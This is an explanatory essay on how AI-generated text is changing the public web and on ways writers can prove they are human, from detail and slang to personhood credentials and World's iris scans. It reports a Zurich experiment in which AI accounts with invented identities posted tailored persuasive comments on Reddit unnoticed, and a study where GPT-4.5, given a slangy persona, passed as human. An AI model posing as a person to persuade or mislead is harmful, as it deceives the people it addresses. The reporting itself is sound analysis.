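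A feed has no such check, because viewers don't pay for each video and the ranking system chooses what comes next. In the TikTok search study, users shared posts with AI imagery about 1.15 times as often as others. Slop can therefore do well in a feed even if hardly anyone would buy it. Broderick (2026), in *An AI-generated internet is boring actually*, thinks this can't last. Broderick argues that people value a post partly because another person chose to share it, and that they may stop logging on if feeds fill up with machine output.

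### Whether people have retreated

Some people had left public feeds long before Appleton made her predictions in 2023. In 2016, The Information reported internal Facebook data showing that users' original posts had fallen 21 percent in a year. In March 2019, before Strickler published his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that private messaging, disappearing stories and small groups were by far the fastest-growing areas of online communication. In a passage that Kissane quotes on wrecka.ge, Strickler attributed the growth of private spaces to the "psychological and reputational cover" they gave people, not to generated text.

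The best-known recent figures come from Meta's antitrust trial in April 2025. Over the previous two years, the share of time people spent on friends' posts had fallen from 22 to 17 percent on Facebook and from 11 to 7 percent on Instagram. Meta wanted the court to hear this because the government accused it of monopolising the business of keeping up with friends, and Meta argued that it competed with TikTok to entertain people. The figures also measure viewing rather than posting. Meta filled more of the feed with videos from strangers, so the share would have fallen even if friends had posted as much as ever.

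Time spent on social media may also have peaked. The Financial Times analysed surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries and found that daily use fell by almost 10 percent between 2022 and the end of 2024. The timing could point to AI, but pandemic restrictions also ended in most countries in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. None of these figures shows that AI sped up the move into private spaces.

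There is some direct testimony that suspicion of AI drives people away, an effect Appleton didn't stress. Gilbert has watched AskHistorians users wrongly accuse one another of using AI. The targets are often real experts, in one case a famous historian, and accusations fall disproportionately on people still learning English and people with disabilities. Moderators sometimes make the same mistake and have banned real people as bots. Some of those accused then withdraw from the forum.

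### Cut off, or left behind?

Rao now thinks people have gone further than hiding in private groups. His essay *Dead Forest Theory*, in his newsletter Contraptions, compares a mature private group to a black hole. He argues that in 2019 people in the cozy web had stopped talking across the public internet but still belonged to one connected world. Since then, each group has built up its own jokes, vocabulary, hierarchy and shared history, which outsiders can't reconstruct from a leaked screenshot because they weren't there. Books, talks and newsletters still circulate in public, but he regards them as debris orbiting the groups and a poor guide to what goes on inside.

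He sees language models as a record of the older public web. They were trained on what people wrote before moving their conversations to private groups, so they contain a great deal about the past and little about what those groups are saying now. He also expects each departure to lead to more, because it makes the public web less worth staying for.

Rao gives a vivid account of how private groups feel from outside, but no measurements. His strongest claim, that groups increasingly *cannot* communicate, goes beyond what he describes. He concedes that some people belong to several communities and connect them, and one person in two group chats can carry news from one to the other. A survey of how much membership overlaps, repeated over several years, would test his idea.

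Kissane objects that retreat suits people who already have money, status and a network. Someone starting out still has to find readers or customers in public, and people organising in an emergency need to be able to find one another. Kissane also argues that the forest metaphor presents the danger as natural, when companies built the machinery and could build it differently, and that it leaves out people in other countries, many of whom have suffered far worse. Kissane notes that more than 90 percent of Facebook's users were outside the United States and Canada, but the company gave them 13 percent of its moderation resources. Even so, Kissane praises Appleton's essay on generative AI for extending the idea "without hype or theology".

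AskHistorians is evidence for Kissane's second point. It is a public forum that has stayed mostly human because volunteers wrote rules and enforce them. Moderation was therefore an alternative to retreating into private spaces, although it takes a great deal of unpaid time.

### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

Appleton expected good writers to close off their work as AI companies scraped it. Peyronnet cites a finding from a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that popular sites restrict AI crawlers more often. This is evidence of resistance to scraping, but a site that restricts crawlers can remain open to every human reader. Many sites list these restrictions in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore.

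A 2025 study by Zhao and Berman, which Peyronnet also cites, estimated that large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23 percent of their total traffic and 14 percent of their human visitors compared with not blocking. Blocking may not hurt AI companies much. Another study in Peyronnet's review found that such opt-outs left models' general knowledge intact and weakened them only in specialised fields, when major publishers withdrew.

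Reddit charges AI companies, including OpenAI, for its data but leaves its threads open to readers. Gilbert points out that the moderators who keep those threads worth buying are unpaid.

Some sites are already losing the search visits that keep publishers open in Peyronnet's model. Peyronnet cites an estimate that Google's AI answers cut daily traffic to the Wikipedia articles they affect by about 15 percent. On 2 December 2026, Business Insider announced it was laying off a quarter of its staff and blamed AI for its falling web traffic. A paywall helps only publications whose readers are willing to pay, so the newcomers Kissane worries about would find it hardest to follow established writers behind one.

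## Ways to prove that you are human, and how each has fared

Writers who stay in public need to convince strangers that a person wrote their work, and Appleton suggests five ways to do it. In the writing itself, they can include concrete and current detail, original thought, or slang that machines don't know. They can also ask an institution to certify that they are human, or turn up in person.

### Concrete, current detail

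Appleton advised people to write about real places, physical sensations, friends who aren't well known and recent events. At the time, ChatGPT's knowledge ended in 2021, and it tended to write in generalities. She compared mentioning a recent event to a hostage holding up yesterday's newspaper.

Models can now search the web as they write and describe what is in a photograph. Even a model that can't search can discuss the news if someone pastes it into the prompt. Jones and Bergen (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, giving the language models recent headlines, a name, a home city and the local time. In each of their 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing a shy 19-year-old, over the real person 73 percent of the time. They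 chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways for interrogators to identify the human. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, but readers can't test a blog post this way because it can't reply.

Invented personal detail also worked on people who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. Over four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts' invented identities included a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers used another model to guess each target's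 age, gender and politics from their old posts, so they could tailor the comments to that person.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments. This supports the fear behind Appleton's Nigel example.

### Original thought

In 2023 Appleton compared the output of language models to a B+ college essay, and urged writers to show critical and original thinking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*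 (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. So an original idea is no longer evidence that a person had it.

A lack of originality can still be a clue that a machine wrote something. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI wrote the other half using the same headlines. The best judges often mentioned originality, stock vocabulary and vaguely optimistic endings. But plenty of people write unoriginal prose, so many of them would fail a test of originality that the best models would pass.

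### Slang and in-group language

Appleton's firmest claim about models was that none would be able to keep up with internet slang and memes. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona that used slang such as "fr" and "ngl", left off full stops, kept most replies under five words and did not know too much. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36 percent of the time when it did not have this persona.

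Shared culture did little to help people tell a human from a model. Some of the interrogators were undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest student slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent among people recruited online.

The experiment shows that a model can use slang convincingly, but not that it can keep up with new slang, because the researchers supplied the examples and "ngl" was already years old. A model with web access can look up last week's meme, but not a joke that exists only in one group chat, and Rao thinks much of the living language has moved to group chats. But such a joke would persuade only the chat's members, who already know the writer, and would baffle the strangers the writer needs to convince. By the time of her Sydney talk,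 Appleton was calling unusual jargon a trick for "the short term".

### Who can tell, and who gets accused

Some readers were very good at spotting machine-written articles. Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used AI for writing and editing to judge 300 articles, and the majority was right about 299 of them, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI-written ones by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human. The five were less reliable individually. One caught only 17 percent of the undisguised articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro model and none of the disguised ones, and another wrongly flagged 23 percent of the human-written articles in the last round.

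Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that people who often used chatbots were no better than anyone else at identifying the human. Their interrogators saw only a few short messages, while the expert readers had whole articles and knew from their own work which words and structures models overuse. Those readers judged text from 2024 models and might not do as well now, since some detectors miss text from the newest models.

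Russell and colleagues also tested four people who rarely or never used AI for writing. These participants labeled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They tended to take fancy words or a neutral tone as signs of AI. The human articles came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, so professional writing and editing didn't prevent false accusations.

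Four people is a tiny sample, and they knew they were looking for AI text. People probably make fewer accusations in everyday reading. But if readers can barely tell AI text from human text, their accusations will be right only about as often as random guesses, so on a forum where AI writes one post in ten, about nine in ten accusations would be wrong.

People accused of using AI can't always clear themselves by offering evidence. In December 2022, weeks before Appleton's essay, moderators of Reddit's r/Art banned the illustrator Ben Moran because a painting looked AI-generated. Moran offered to share the working file, but a moderator replied that the style was the problem even if Moran had painted it. AI detectors can also wrongly flag human work. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Weixin Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors flagged an average of 61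 percent of essays that English learners had written for a language exam.

### Personhood credentials

Certification, the fourth method, avoids judging the writing at all. Appleton, who doubted it would work, imagined people registering in person and receiving a badge that might appear beside their pages in search results. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a more private version. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which does not reveal which person. It works as follows:

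1. A person enrols with an issuer, which could be a government or a private organisation. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has never had one of its credentials before. The check relies on something offline, such as a visit in person or a passport.
2. The issuer grants one credential, which the person can keep on a phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the holder has a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal the credential itself.
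4. The website knows the holder only by a pseudonym for that site. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. Other sites see different pseudonyms, and nobody can link them through the credential, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.
5. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm it again from time to time, which makes it harder to steal or sell.

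This design assumes that AI can't pass for a person offline or break the current cryptography. If models learn to break it, issuers will have to replace it.

#### What 10,000 fake accounts would cost

Suppose someone wants 10,000 fake accounts on a site and can buy ordinary ones for 10 cents each, or $1,000 in total. If the site allows only one account per credential, the buyer needs 10,000 people to lend theirs, which costs $200,000 at $20 a person.

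In general, the number of people needed is

N / (k × m)

where N is the number of accounts, k is the number the site allows per credential, and m is the number of issuers it accepts. A site that allows three accounts per credential and accepts two issuers brings the number down to about 1,667 people, and the cost to about $33,000 if each person lends both credentials for $20. The prices are invented, but they show how the cost comes to depend on recruiting people, which AI doesn't make much cheaper. Bans also hurt more, because a banned person can't keep coming back under new names.

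If a site doesn't limit the number of accounts per credential, most of this protection disappears. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" would then appear, where people verify many accounts and hand them to bots.

#### Why Nigel passes

A credential shows that a person holds the account, but that person may not have written the posts. Nigel can verify his one account on each site and have his agent write for him. Adler and colleagues accept this, giving the example of someone who lets an AI agent run a scam from a verified dating profile. They also list being able to vouch for an AI assistant as a benefit of credentials. Credentials would hinder Appleton's imagined lobbyists more, because they would need hundreds of real people to verify their invented influencers.

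Credentials could also harm people who don't have them. Readers may discount what unverified people write, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system built on passports or national IDs would exclude many of them.

### World's iris scans

Worldcoin, the eyeball-scanning project Appleton mentioned in her talks, is now called World. Its scanner, a sphere called the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. World converts the iris image into a code and compares it with the codes of people already enrolled. World had more than 4 million registrations by March 2024, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision* (2024). Two years later, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the figure at about 17.9 million people,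 roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population.

World attracted many of its users by giving away its own cryptocurrency, and regulators have objected to that. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and that the Philippines told the project to stop. Authorities in both countries found that the payments had undermined people's consent. Spain temporarily banned the project after complaints that it was collecting children's data and giving people too little information. *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024) reports that the project had scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong before the privacy commissioner ordered it to stop, calling its collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive.

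The German case concerns how the system works. In December 2024, a regulator found that World had not met European data protection rules, Davies reported in *German watchdog orders Sam Altman's biometric ID project World to delete data* (2024). In its order, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) told the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes it was still keeping to compare with those of new users. But an issuer that relies on irises can't limit each person to one credential without somehow comparing new applicants with old ones. World now keeps the signed face image on the user's own phone, so it holds less data, but it still needs to compare applicants.

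Altman also runs OpenAI, so one of his companies sells protection against fakes that the other makes easier to produce. Some of World's first business partners also have a financial interest. Torpey notes that Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's crypto arm, both connected with World's launch on Zoom, had bought its cryptocurrency.

### Which sites ask for proof

By late 2026 several well-known services offered or were testing human checks, mostly through World.

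| Service | Check | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | World ID, compared with live video | Staff of business customers that adopt it |
| Tinder | World ID | Users in Japan and the United States who want to show that a real person is behind their profile |
| Docusign | World ID | People signing documents in a trial |
| Concert tickets | World ID | Fans who want tickets that an artist has reserved for verified people |
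| Reddit | Face ID, passkeys and similar methods | Accounts that Reddit suspects of being automated |

Reddit announced its checks in March 2026, shortly after its rival Digg shut down. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* reports that Digg had failed to contain its bots. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit said it was also considering World ID, but that most users would never see a check. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to confirm that a person was behind an account without finding out who, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

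Reddit's checks are weaker than a personhood credential. A passkey, a login key stored on a device, shows that someone can unlock the device but doesn't stop that person from opening several accounts. Reddit also isn't trying to stop people like Nigel, since its policies, according to Slashdot, allow people to write posts with AI unless a forum's moderators object.

Someone who wants to plant an advert can also buy an established account that looks ordinary. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) calculates that, at 2 cents each, 40 cents buys enough upvotes to put a planted post in the same range as the posts that chatbots quote.

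World has shown that certifying millions of people is technically possible. But none of these services requires every user to prove they are human, so Appleton's judgement that certification is impractical for the web as a whole still stands. Companies are also starting to apply the technology to AI agents, a use she didn't discuss. Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to confirm that a person approved an agent's actions, and World's new tools for banks also verify agents, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

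### Meeting in person

In January 2023 Appleton thought people could still use Zoom to check that someone was human, but not for much longer. She was right, and it happened sooner than most of her forecasts required. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Deepfake fraud cost businesses more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026).

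To make video calls trustworthy again, Zoom's new check compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and frames from the call, then puts a badge on the participant's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. After the initial check, the badge shows only that the account passed earlier, not that the face on screen is real, so Zoom lets hosts request a new check during a call. Although the check is remote, participants must first visit an Orb, and World is offering to install Orbs in clients' offices.

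The clearest evidence that meeting in person has become more valuable comes from hiring and education. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that companies including Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back some face-to-face interviews, partly because candidates were using AI to cheat in remote ones. It had earlier reported that sales of the booklets American students use for handwritten exams were up more than 30 percent at Texas A&M University and nearly 50 percent at the University of Florida.

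The employers and teachers already knew that the candidate or student existed, and mostly wanted to know whose answers they were getting. An exam hall can settle that because somebody watches the students write, whereas having coffee with Nigel doesn't show a reader whether he wrote his own work. Appleton also expected people to socialise in person and move to cities because they distrust strangers online, but these examples don't show that happening.

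She also recognized that relying on meeting in person would exclude people. Disabled people, parents of young children, people caring for elderly relatives and those in remote places can't easily travel to prove they are human, and many others can't afford to live in a big city. She offered no solution. Credentials could help if issuers accepted documents that people already hold, but a system that requires visiting a scanner has the same problem as meeting in person.

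### The case for not taking the test

Nicholas Ferrell, who runs the independent site The New Leaf Journal, likes much of Appleton's advice but rejects the idea of a reverse Turing test. He argues that writers can't control whether strangers believe them and have no duty to prove anything to people who don't. They should try to produce good work by a person for other people. That standard also excludes a lot of human writing, such as articles stuffed with keywords for search engines.

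The experiments support him on the first point. Readers with little experience of AI writing flagged half the professional articles they saw as AI-written, and Moran's offer of a working file achieved nothing. The marks of a human writer are also easy to copy, as GPT-4.5 showed by leaving out full stops. A writer who adds slang or mistakes to seem human may make the prose worse without proving anything.

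But Ferrell pays for his own server and isn't paid for his articles, so an accusation would do him little harm. A student facing a misconduct hearing or a freelancer whose client refuses to pay can't ignore one. Drafts, notes and a document's editing history will help them more than any change of style, if the person judging the case is willing to look at that evidence.

Ferrell suggests that writers vouch for one another instead of seeking certification. They can do this through ordinary links, blogrolls (lists of recommended sites) and webrings (groups of sites that link to one another). This resembles the network in Appleton's talks, in which people who have met offline confirm that others are real. Linking costs almost nothing, requires no eye scans, and is open to people who can't travel. But invented influencers could easily recommend one another too, so a recommendation is useful only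 if it comes from someone the reader already has reason to trust.
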